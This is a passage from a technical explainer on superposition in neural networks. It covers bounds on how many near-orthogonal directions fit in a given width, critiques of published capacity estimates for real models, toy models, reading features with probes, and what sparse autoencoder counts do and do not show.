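3. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is below m² × e^(−dε²/2).
4. If this number is at most 1, then at least one choice of signs has no such pair. Solving for m gives

$$m = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

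For ε = 0.1, the random method guarantees 28,000 directions at a width of 4,096 and 6 × 10¹⁷ at a width of 16,384. At a width of 768 it guarantees only six, although 768 perpendicular directions exist. It guarantees more than d directions only above a width of about 3,200.

The estimate depends heavily on the constant in the exponent. Princeton University's *The Physics of Representations*, a textbook chapter on superposition, gives the number of directions as roughly exp(dε²), without dividing the exponent by 4. At a width of 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this gives 6 × 10¹⁷ directions instead of 28,000. The shorter formula correctly describes exponential growth, but it can't be used to estimate the number for a particular model.

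### Average and worst overlaps

One can also fix the number of random directions and ask how much they overlap. There are two different ways to measure this. One is to find, for each direction, the other direction that overlaps it most, and to average these worst overlaps over all m directions. The other is to find the single worst pair in the whole set. For large d, they are roughly

$$\text{average worst overlap} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}, \qquad \text{worst pair} \approx \sqrt{\frac{4\ln m}{d}}$$

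The worst pair's cosine is about √2 times as large because it is the maximum over roughly m²/2 cosines instead of m, and ln(m²) is 2 ln m. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives the distribution of these extreme angles. The table uses the exact distribution of the cosine, which gives slightly smaller values than the two formulas.

| Directions m | Width d | Average worst overlap | Worst pair |
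|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 4,096 | 0.067 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 768 | 0.163 | 0.230 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.083 | 0.118 |

The largest overlap between any two of ten trillion random directions at the width of Llama 3 70B (8,192 dimensions) is about half the largest overlap among 100,000 at the width of the smallest GPT-2 (768 dimensions). The number of directions affects this overlap only through its logarithm, so having a hundred million times as many directions raises the overlap less than the roughly tenfold increase in width lowers it.

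### Constructions and ceilings

The random-sign construction proves that at least a certain number of directions fit, but it doesn't establish an upper limit.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the result people cite most often in this context, also gives a construction. It states that one can map any n points into a space with on the order of ln(n)/ε² dimensions while changing the distances between them by a factor of at most about 1 ± ε. If the points are m perpendicular vectors and the origin, their images give m near-orthogonal directions. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) applies a common version of the lemma to 768 dimensions and finds that it guarantees only 13 directions, even with overlaps of roughly one third allowed. The lemma is weak here because it preserves the distances in any set of points, which is much more than near-orthogonality requires.

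*Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proved that some sets of n points need about ln(n)/ε² dimensions. This result does not limit the number of near-orthogonal directions, because sets of perpendicular vectors can need fewer dimensions when ε is small, as Larsen and Nelson had already pointed out in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014).

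Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, improves the construction. Applied to m perpendicular vectors, the new theorem gives directions in d dimensions with overlaps of at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 + m/d)}{d}}$$

The logarithm now contains m/d instead of m, which helps most when m is a small multiple of d. Jain's method repeatedly halves the number of dimensions. In each round, a random walk gradually changes the map, and once a distance has drifted too far, later steps hold it fixed. A map between spaces of about r dimensions has about r² adjustable numbers, so the walk can keep changing the map while holding about r² distances fixed. Random projection cannot correct its worst cases this way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the random walk that the proof is based on.

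The Welch bound is a ceiling, and its proof is short:

1. Write the cosines of all pairs of the m vectors in a square table, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table add up to m, and at most d of them are nonzero because the vectors have only d coordinates.
2. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least m²/d, which is the value when all d of them are equal.
3. The same sum equals the sum of all squared entries in the table, which is at most m + m(m − 1)ε².
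4. Combining the two gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

For the three colours in the plane, the bound is ½, so no other arrangement of three directions does better. Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain that sets that meet the bound exactly are equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of vectors overlaps equally and the vectors cover all dimensions evenly.

The Welch bound limits the number of directions only when the allowed overlap ε is small. The bound is about 0.7/√d with twice as many directions as dimensions, and it never exceeds 1/√d, however many directions there are. At a width of 768, it therefore sets no limit on the number of directions once ε reaches about 0.036.

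For larger overlaps, Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, gives a ceiling by raising every entry of the table to some power p. The diagonal stays at 1, while overlaps of 0.1 shrink to 0.001 if p is 3. The new table can have more nonzero eigenvalues than the old one, but at most "d + p − 1 choose p" of them. Applying steps 1 to 3 to this table, with a suitable p, gives

$$d \ge \frac{c \ln m}{\varepsilon^2 \ln(1/\varepsilon)}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \le e^{d\varepsilon^2 \ln(1/\varepsilon)/c}$$

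for some constant c, as long as ε is between 1/√m and ½. The exponent differs from that of the random construction by a constant and the factor ln(1/ε). Alon left open whether this factor can be removed when m is large enough for a given ε.

This ceiling is too high to be useful for a particular model. At a width of 4,096 and ε = 0.0645, a value estimated below for a real model, the ceiling is more than 10¹⁰⁰ directions.

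### An estimate for real models

Estimating how many directions a trained model has available requires a value of ε for that model. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates ε from the token embeddings. The cosines of all pairs of embeddings usually form a bell-shaped distribution with a longer right tail, which contains pairs of related tokens, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Guha takes the mean plus two standard deviations as the boundary between unrelated and related tokens, and uses this value as ε, the overlap allowed between unrelated directions.

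Across dozens of open models, the estimates fall into two classes:

- In one class, ε is above 0.2 and the average cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. These are mostly narrower models, and nearly all of them use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.
- In the other class, ε is below 0.1 and the cosines cluster around zero. These are mostly wider models.

Guha concludes that models in the high class don't use near-orthogonal directions for their embeddings, and gives no capacity for those models. The smallest GPT-2 would belong to this class. Luisto measured an average cosine of 0.27 between the model's embeddings, with a standard deviation of 0.054, which gives an ε of 0.38. But much of that average could come from a shared offset, which subtracting the mean would remove.

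To estimate how many directions fit for a given ε, Guha generated sets of m random vectors in d dimensions. For each combination of m and d, he ran 1,000 trials and kept the set whose worst pair overlapped least. The results fit the formula m = exp(dε²/3.03). For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and an estimated ε of 0.0645, the formula gives 277 directions. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so Guha infers that training packs directions far more tightly than chance.

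He then started from random vectors and used gradient descent to reduce their largest overlaps. These experiments covered 2,000 to 32,000 vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The formula for random vectors fitted the results very badly, with an average error of 975% even after he refitted its constant. Replacing ln m with ln(m/d) reduced the error to 8%:

$$m \le d\, e^{d\varepsilon^2/1.29}$$

This has the same form as Jain's theorem, which is good evidence that m/d is the right quantity. A version with four fitted numbers instead of one reduced the error to 5%. Guha used this version to estimate each model's capacity and got about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

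The estimates are extremely sensitive to ε. At a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 raises the capacity from 2.4 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁴ directions. Widening a model from 2,048 to 3,072 dimensions at ε = 0.09 raises the capacity only thirtyfold. Guha therefore considers the absolute numbers unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

### Two different overlaps

A more basic problem is that the comparison between 277 directions and 32,000 tokens uses two different definitions of ε. In the formulas, ε is the largest overlap between any two directions. The ε from the embeddings is a threshold that many pairs exceed. If the cosines were normally distributed, about 2.3% of the 512 million token pairs in Llama 2 7B, or about 12 million, would exceed it.

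For 32,000 random vectors at a width of 4,096, the two quantities are:

- Mean plus two standard deviations: 2/√4,096, or 0.031
- Worst pair: 0.095

Llama 2 7B's value of 0.0645 lies between them. The like-for-like comparison is with 0.031, which means the trained embeddings overlap twice as much as random ones. The figure of 277 comes from comparing Llama's value with the worst random pair instead, which makes the overlap look very small. The trained embeddings also overlap much more than Guha's optimised vectors. His formula puts the worst pair among 32,000 of those at about 0.025, well below the threshold that millions of Llama's pairs exceed.

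The same is true of the other models. The table compares some of Guha's estimates with the mean plus two standard deviations for random directions.

| Model | Width d | Guha's ε | Same measure, random directions | Guha's capacity, in directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 460,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 40 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 6.4 million |
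| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 1.2 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 44 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 120 billion |

For every model in the low class, ε is 1.4 to 4.5 times the random value, as expected if embeddings start out random and training then moves related tokens closer together. These values are not evidence that training packs directions tightly.

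The method also estimates a higher capacity for models whose embeddings overlap more. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, but the estimate for Llama 2 is nearly 200 million times higher, only because its embeddings are less orthogonal. It seems unlikely that Llama 2 has room for so many more features.

Guha also finds that wider models tend to have a smaller ε, and suggests that they may favour stability over capacity. A simpler explanation is that the cosines between random vectors shrink as 1/√d, so wider models would show this trend even if training did not favour stability.

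The figure of 40 million is an extrapolation far beyond the largest experiment, which had 32,000 vectors. For Llama 2 7B, the formula with one fitted number gives 2.2 billion directions instead of 40 million, although both versions fit the experiments well.

### Is random placement already near-optimal?

Guha argues that optimised directions greatly outnumber random ones, but another argument holds that optimising barely helps. The cap around a direction is the part of the sphere whose points have a cosine above ε with that direction. The total area of m such caps equals the area of the sphere when ε is about √(2 ln m / d), which is also the average worst overlap of m random directions. If the caps could not overlap, no arrangement of m directions could get much below this value.

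But the caps can overlap, since near-orthogonality requires only that the centre of each cap lies outside all the others. The calculation therefore gives a minimum number of directions that fit, not a maximum, because another direction can be added as long as the caps don't cover the whole sphere.

If directions must be at least a given angle apart, the caps around them are guaranteed not to overlap only when each cap's angular radius is at most half that angle. Dividing the sphere's area by the area of one such cap gives an upper limit on the number of directions, but this limit is far too high. Luisto calculated that area alone would allow 7 × 10¹¹⁶ exactly perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions, when only 768 fit.

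A better test is to look at arrangements that people have actually found. Luisto tried several methods, including one that treats the directions as particles that repel each other. Coding theory supplies much larger sets:

- **Kerdock codes.** As *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) explains, these codes give d/2 + 1 sets of d perpendicular directions, in which any two directions from different sets overlap by exactly 1/√d. At a width of 4,096 that makes 8.4 million directions with overlaps of at most 1/64. Such collections don't exist at every width. According to *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013), there are at most three such sets when d is four times an odd number.
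- **Delsarte–Goethals codes.** These allow larger overlaps and contain many more directions. The formulas in *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) give 35 trillion directions at a width of 4,096, with overlaps of at most 1/16.

The table compares these arrangements with random directions. The 32,000 optimised directions use Guha's formula, within the range of his experiments.

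| Width d | Directions m | Worst pair, random | Worst pair, arranged | Method | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.032 | Luisto | 0.017 |
| 768 | 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.082 | Luisto | 0.034 |
| 4,096 | 32,000 | 0.095 | 0.025 | Guha | 0.015 |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 0.12 | 0.016 | Kerdock | 0.016 |
| 4,096 | 35 trillion | 0.17 | 0.063 | Delsarte–Goethals | 0.016 |

When m is a small multiple of d, random placement is clearly not near-optimal. With 1,000 directions in 768 dimensions, arranging them reduces the worst overlap to less than a fifth of its value under random placement. An improvement would be expected, because 768 of the directions could be exactly perpendicular and random placement doesn't exploit this. At 8,000 directions, Luisto's improvement is only a factor of 2.4, but his methods had not reached the limit. Guha's formula suggests a worst overlap of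 about 0.06, compared with Luisto's 0.082.

Even when m is billions of times larger than d, the best arrangement in the table has a little over a third of the overlap of random directions. Because the number of directions grows exponentially with ε², this reduction lets far more of them fit. At a width of 4,096 and ε = 1/16, the code gives 35 trillion directions, compared with the 54 that the random construction guarantees.

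The codes also exceed the capacity that Guha calls an upper bound. The 35 trillion directions are nearly a million times his limit of 40 million, yet they overlap less than the ε of 0.0645 he estimated for Llama 2 7B. His formula describes how many directions gradient descent found in his experiments, which is fewer than geometry allows.

If ε stays fixed while d grows, the number of directions given by random placement and Alon's upper bound both grow exponentially with d, and their exponents differ only by a constant factor and a factor of ln(1/ε). Random placement therefore correctly predicts that the maximum number of directions grows exponentially, but its estimate for a particular model can be off by many orders of magnitude.

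It may still better describe what models do, because the codes are exact algebraic patterns and there is no evidence that training produces anything like them.

### Why room is not storage

These directions exist in any d-dimensional space, whatever the model's weights. An untrained model with a width of 4,096 has learned no features, but it has room for the same 35 trillion directions as a trained one.

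To store a feature along a direction, a model needs weights that add a vector in that direction to the hidden state when the feature is present. Other weights must respond to that vector for the feature to affect the output. Guha acknowledges that a model may not be able to use all the directions that fit, given its depth, attention heads and feed-forward layers. A model can combine the vectors that its neurons and attention heads add, but it must learn every useful combination from its training data.

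The overlap between pairs also doesn't show how many features a model can read from one hidden state, because the small errors from several active features add up.

Evidence that a model stores a particular feature has to come from probes and interventions on the model itself. For example, when Anthropic researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's behaviour changed predictably. This is much stronger evidence that the model stores that feature than any count of how many near-orthogonal directions fit.

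## Reading several features from one vector

A hidden state usually has to represent many features together. After "The soup is too", it must show that the text is in English, that it is about food and that an adjective should come next. If each feature has a direction, the model can represent all of them by adding their vectors. Let z_i be the value of feature i, which is zero when the feature is absent, and let v_i be its representation vector. The hidden state is then

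$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, v_i$$

Most of the m features are absent from any one text, so most terms are zero. If at most k features are ever active together, the inputs are k-sparse.

To read feature i, one takes the dot product of h with the feature's probe vector g_i. If we scale the probe so that g_i · v_i = 1, this gives

$$g_i \cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(g_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Every other active feature adds its value times the overlap between its representation vector and the probe. Inactive features add nothing, so the size of the interference depends on how many features are active and only indirectly on how many exist.

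The three colour directions from the last section, whose pairwise dot products are all −½, are a small example in which each vector serves as its own probe.

| Active features | Hidden state | Readings for red, green, blue | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
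| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only red is active, all the interference is negative, and setting negative readings to zero removes it. With two colours active, the readings are too low. With all three active, the vectors cancel, and the hidden state is the same as when none is active. Shi, Li and colleagues use this arrangement in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), to show that well-separated directions don't guarantee that the active features can be read from their sum.

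### Two features in one dimension

The survey also includes a smaller case in which two features share a single number. Their representation vectors are +1 and −1, so the hidden state is h = z₁ − z₂. The features z₁ and z₂ are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently.

The best linear estimate of z₁ is p + h/2. It explains exactly half of the variance of z₁, however rare the features are, because h is the difference between z₁ and an independent quantity with the same variance. If p is small and only the first feature is present, the estimate is about ½ instead of 1.

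A ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, does much better. ReLU(h) equals z₁ and ReLU(−h) equals z₂ in every case except when both features are present. Then h is zero and both readings are wrong. This happens with probability p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of variance explained is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

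This is 89% for features present a tenth of the time and 99% for features present a hundredth of the time. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing, since a single ReLU neuron might read the feature almost perfectly.

### Toy models of superposition

These arrangements were designed by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether training would find them without help. They used small networks and made-up data, so that they knew what the true features were:

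1. Each input is a list of m feature values. A value is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. The network multiplies each value by a learned vector v_i and adds up the results, which gives a hidden state with d coordinates, fewer than m.
3. It reads each feature back with the same vector, adds a learned offset c_i and applies a ReLU:

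$$\hat z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

4. Training minimises the squared error of these readings, with more weight on some features than on others.

A second kind of network had no ReLU. With 20 features and five dimensions, it stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15, no matter how sparse the features were. The network with a ReLU did the same when all features were always active, but began to store more than five as the features became sparser. It first arranged the less important features in pairs with opposite directions, then used more complicated shapes as sparsity increased.

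Storing an extra feature lets the network read that feature when it is present, but also interferes with the readings of other features. Without a ReLU, the harm from storing more than d features always exceeds the benefit. A ReLU reduces the harm by setting negative readings to zero, which removes all negative interference when only one feature is active, as in the colour example. A negative offset c_i pushes small positive interference below zero, so the ReLU removes that too. The offset also lowers the readings of features that are present, and the network compensates by making their vectors longer. The remaining errors come mostly from inputs with several active features, which are rare when features are sparse.

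Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{|v_i|^2}{\sum_j (\hat v_i \cdot v_j)^2}$$

where v̂_i is v_i scaled to length 1. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores ½. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, including ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for opposite pairs and ⅖ for pentagons. The scores can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so at ⅖ each, 30 dimensions hold at most 75 features.

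The networks gave perpendicular directions to features that tended to occur together, where there was room, and opposite directions to features that never did. This makes sense because two features interfere most harmfully with each other's readings when both are present.

The experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and the network has a nonlinear step. They are weaker evidence about the shapes that the features form. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the polygons they found resulted partly from their set-up, and Shi and colleagues report that a similar model with a quadratic output forms one large block of overlapping features instead.

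### Representation vectors and probe vectors

The toy networks use the same vector to store a feature and to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) drops this restriction and splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that the hidden state h is a sum of representation vectors, as in the first formula of this section. The second, linear accessibility, is that every feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with h is within a stated error δ of the feature's value. The two features in one dimension satisfy the first claim but not the second.

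When a feature's probe can differ from its representation vector, interference depends on the angle between the probe and the other features' representation vectors. Suppose the features "cat" and "happy" have representation vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.71, so neither vector works well as its own feature's probe. But the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read both features without error, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector.

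Garg and colleagues take this to an extreme. In a simplified version of their construction, we start with near-orthogonal vectors of length 1, each serving as both the representation vector and the probe for one feature. We then choose two extra directions perpendicular to those vectors and to each other, and add three units of one to every representation vector and three units of the other to every probe. Any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, and the probe for a feature has a cosine of only 0.1 with the vector that represents it. The representation vectors now have the shared offset described in the section on cosine similarity, but all the readings stay the same.

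A set of features can therefore be easy to read even if their representation vectors are far from orthogonal. Each probe has to nearly match its representation vector, and different features have to be nearly orthogonal, only when all the probes and representation vectors have lengths close to 1. The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders. They use one set of weights to detect features and another to rebuild the hidden state, and neither set gives a feature's "true" direction.

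### How much width reading requires

Without the restriction to dot products, reading the features is a problem in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. A standard method, basis pursuit, finds the feature values that produce h with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and h is (0.6, 0.8). The third feature alone produces h with a sum of 1, while the first two together need 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so basis pursuit selects the third. Dot products would give readings of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, suggesting that all three were present.

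With suitable representation vectors, such as random ones, this method recovers every k-sparse input exactly at a width of order

$$k \ln \frac{m}{k}$$

Reading with dot products takes more room. Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² ln m is enough, and that at least this order is necessary:

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

The constants in both depend on the allowed error δ. Doubling the number of active features k requires about twice the width d with basis pursuit and nearly four times with dot products. In both, the total number of features m appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k the number of readable features can grow exponentially with d.

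The proof that order k² ln m is enough takes one step beyond the last section. If every overlap is at most δ/k and at most k features are active with values between −1 and 1, the interference is at most k × δ/k = δ. Random vectors of plus and minus signs achieve such overlaps at a width of 4 ln m/ε², and setting ε = δ/k gives

$$d = \frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\delta^2}$$

The proof of the lower limit must also cover cases in which probes differ from representation vectors. It supposes that d is too small and finds an input that breaks a reading:

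1. Write the dot product of every probe with every representation vector in a square table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Because all the vectors have d coordinates, the table has rank at most d, meaning that d of its rows are enough to build all the others.
2. Alon's theorem, which gave the ceiling on near-orthogonal directions, says that a table with 1s on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair with an overlap above δ/k.
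3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, turns this into a count. If every large group contains such a pair, there must be so many pairs that some single probe overlaps by more than δ/k with at least 2k features.
4. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. An input in which exactly these k features are active gives an error of more than δ.

A neuron also has an offset and a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues prove that these don't lower the required order of growth, as long as the function never decreases. This is compatible with the ReLU's success in the toy models, because the theorem is about reading every combination of k features correctly, while the toy models were scored on average error. With two features in one dimension, the ReLU fails whenever both are active. If this is rare, it adds little to the average error, but it still means that the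 ReLU doesn't read every combination correctly for k = 2.

### A million features, twenty of them active

Suppose a model has a million features, each either 0 or 1, and at most 20 are active at once. An error below 0.5 is then good enough, since a threshold at ½ separates present from absent. The random construction gives

$$d = \frac{4 \times 20^2 \times \ln 1{,}000{,}000}{0.5^2} \approx 88{,}000$$

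That is more than five times the width of Llama 3 405B. A smaller width also works, because keeping each overlap below 0.025 separately is stricter than necessary. If we instead bound the sum of 20 overlaps, for every choice of 20 features, the same random construction works at a width of about 40,000. The formula for basis pursuit gives a width of 216 times a constant.

At a width of 4,096, the typical error is far smaller than these figures suggest. The overlap between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64. The signs of the overlaps are random, so they mostly cancel when added. The interference from 20 active features has a standard deviation of √20/64, or about 0.07, so an error of 0.5 would be about seven standard deviations.

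How accurately features can be read depends heavily on how many are active. The table assumes a million random directions at this width, with the active features chosen independently of those directions. A false alarm is an absent feature whose reading is above ½.

| Active features k | Typical interference | False alarms per hidden state, among a million features |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.0000004 |
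| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 |

Even for k = 20, some inputs make an absent feature look present. For any given feature, take the 20 of the million others that overlap most with it in the positive direction. If exactly those 20 were active, their interference would be about 1.4, and the absent feature would look more than fully present. A worst-case bound has to allow for this input, but a language model doesn't have to if no text ever combines those 20 features. The figure of 88,000 is therefore no evidence that a model with a width of 4,096 can't use a million features.

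The figure of 0.07 is not evidence that it can, either, because the features in real text are not a random selection. A recipe activates features for food, kitchens, quantities and instructions together. If training gives these related features perpendicular directions, as in the toy models, the interference is below 0.07. If it gives them similar directions, their errors add up instead of canceling. Twenty overlaps of 0.025 with the same sign add up to 0.5.

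Also, a layer that can read any one feature can't necessarily read all of them at once. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many probes as it has neurons. A feed-forward step in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, so it can't have a separate probe for each of a million features.

### Loss and width

If interference limits how well models predict, wider models should predict better by an amount we can calculate. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a version of the toy model in which some features are much more common than others. They controlled how many features the network stored by changing how strongly training shrinks or stretches the representation vectors.

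When the network stored only the most common features, the error came from the features it had dropped, and how fast it fell with width d depended on how common those features were. When the network stored all the features with overlaps, the error fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because an active feature j adds v_i · v_j to the reading of feature i, and the square of this term averages about 1/d when many vectors share d dimensions. The error no longer followed this 1/d scaling when a few features were extremely common compared with the rest.

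Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its unembedding as its vector. The average squared cosine between unembeddings fell roughly as 1/d. The researchers fitted the models' loss, which measures how badly they predict text, with

$$\text{loss} = \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}} + \text{constant}$$

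where the constant covers whatever doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the first term. For Chinchilla, a well-known set of models from research on scaling, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

These exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but Shi and colleagues object that a match does not identify the mechanism. The measurements cover only the unembeddings, and other processes could produce a similar exponent. The finding about squared cosines adds little evidence, since random vectors also have an average squared cosine of 1/d.

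Wider models in these families also have more layers, so the fit can't separate the effect of less interference from that of more processing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the two effects should be similar in size because model builders balance width against depth. That is plausible, but it means the exponent of 0.91 depends partly on a loss that their theory doesn't describe. A better test would change the interference in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed, and check whether the loss changes as predicted. Liu and colleagues did this in the toy model, where more superposition at the same width lowered the loss.

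### Computing new features

Besides preserving features in the hidden state, a transformer must compute new features from them. For example, from "the text is in French" and "the text is a question", it might compute "the text is a French question", which is true only if both are.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that this takes much more width than storage. They consider networks that must compute m′ such combinations of two features, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. For a fixed number of active features, storing m′ features takes a width of order log m′. Computing them takes at least order

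$$\sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

The simplest version of the proof counts possible tasks:

1. A network of fixed design can compute different lists of combinations only if its parameters differ.
2. The same m′ combinations can appear in m′! different orders, and each order is a different task.
3. The parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′.
4. A fixed number of d × d matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry contains a number of bits proportional to d², so d² must be at least of order m′ log m′.

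For a million combinations, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. A square matrix with 16 bits per entry holds that many bits when its width is about 1,075. A network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d combinations, although it can store exponentially many features. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches this limit and makes no errors when at most two inputs are active. They conclude that parameter count is a better guide to how many features a model computes than width is.

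The limit applies to a design that must be able to handle any list of combinations, but a single, regular task can need less. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a layer that checks every pair of input features at once. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features and fires only if at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons that receive both features of a pair shows whether both are active. Other active features sometimes make the same neurons fire, but rarely enough for the check to work if few features are active at once.

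Shi and colleagues warn that finding "French question" with a probe does not show that a model learned to compute it, because even suitable random layers make all these pairs readable.

The evidence that training produces such computations is less clear than the evidence for storage. The 2022 toy models included a network that learned to compute the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. In a later experiment, a network with 50 neurons seemed to apply a ReLU to 100 separate features better than one that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. According to Shi and colleagues, follow-up work traced the advantage to accidental mixing of the features in the target. Without the mixing, a network trained on squared error handled half of the features and dropped the others. Training with higher powers of the error, which give large errors more weight, produced a shared code in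 which each feature used five to seven neurons.

### What sparse autoencoders count

Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a few vectors on a long list. Among the largest lists, one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million vectors, of which about 12 million were ever active, and one for GPT-4 had 16 million. Adler and Shavit note that the Anthropic researchers thought it quite likely that they were still "orders of magnitude short" of finding all of Claude's features.

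These are not counts of features, because the researchers choose the length of the list before training begins. The team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, said that 30 million vectors would not establish 30 million features, since many probably overlap. Shi and colleagues collect several reasons why a list can be misleading:

- **Splitting.** For artificial data with exactly two true features, a list of 1,000 vectors scored better on the training objective than the best list of two. A longer list may therefore divide features instead of finding more.
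- **Absorption.** In Gemma 2 2B, a vector for words that begin with S stayed inactive on the word "short", because a vector for "short" had taken over its role.
- **Good reconstruction with wrong vectors.** In a test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the directions. Another type found 99.9% of them on the same data.

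The first two problems make a list's length unreliable because splitting inflates the number of vectors per feature and absorption leaves gaps in what each vector detects. The third problem is more serious because a language model has no known directions to compare with.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also offers evidence that the lists are less arbitrary than this suggests. Assuming that hidden states are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, it proves that, under certain conditions, longer lists should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Suppose a short list had a single vector for "a tree beside a pavement". Describing a tree in a forest would require another vector for "no pavement", so the list would need as many vectors as if it had "tree" and "pavement" separately. This favours learning the separate features during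 training.

The theory predicts that many vectors on a short list will reappear on every longer one. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 vectors on two text embedding models. About 70% of the vectors on lists of roughly 4,000 had matches on all five longer lists. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their vectors. For the directions of greatest variance, the share was usually zero and never above 15%. Some broad features disappeared from a longer list but came back on a still longer one.

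This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders find something stable in the data, and it counts against the view that splitting explains most of what they find. It doesn't establish the total number of features. Seventy per cent of 4,000 is 2,800, and many models could hold that many features without superposition. Peng and colleagues treat the true number as unknown.

The number of active features is just as uncertain. It is also a setting, and a standard comparison of autoencoders covers values from about 40 to 200 active vectors per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used toy models with known features to show that the wrong setting produces the wrong vectors. Researchers can't check the setting this way in a real model because they don't know its true features. In the example with a million random directions at a width of 4,096, increasing the number of active features from 50 to 200 raises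 the number of false alarms from three to about 12,000.

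## Counting the states of a quantised vector

Interference limits what a model can read from a hidden state even if every coordinate is an exact real number. Hardware sets another limit, because it stores each coordinate in a fixed number of bits, b. A coordinate can then take at most 2^b values, and a quantised state with d coordinates can take at most

$$2^b \times 2^b \times \dots \times 2^b = 2^{db}$$

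values, so it carries at most db bits. Two coordinates of one bit each, for example, have the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11. At the width of the smallest GPT-2 the numbers become enormous:

| Bits per coordinate b | Total bits for d = 768 | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | about 10²³¹ |
| 4 | 3,072 | about 10⁹²⁵ |
| 8 | 6,144 | about 10¹⁸⁵⁰ |
| 16 | 12,288 | about 10³⁶⁹⁹ |

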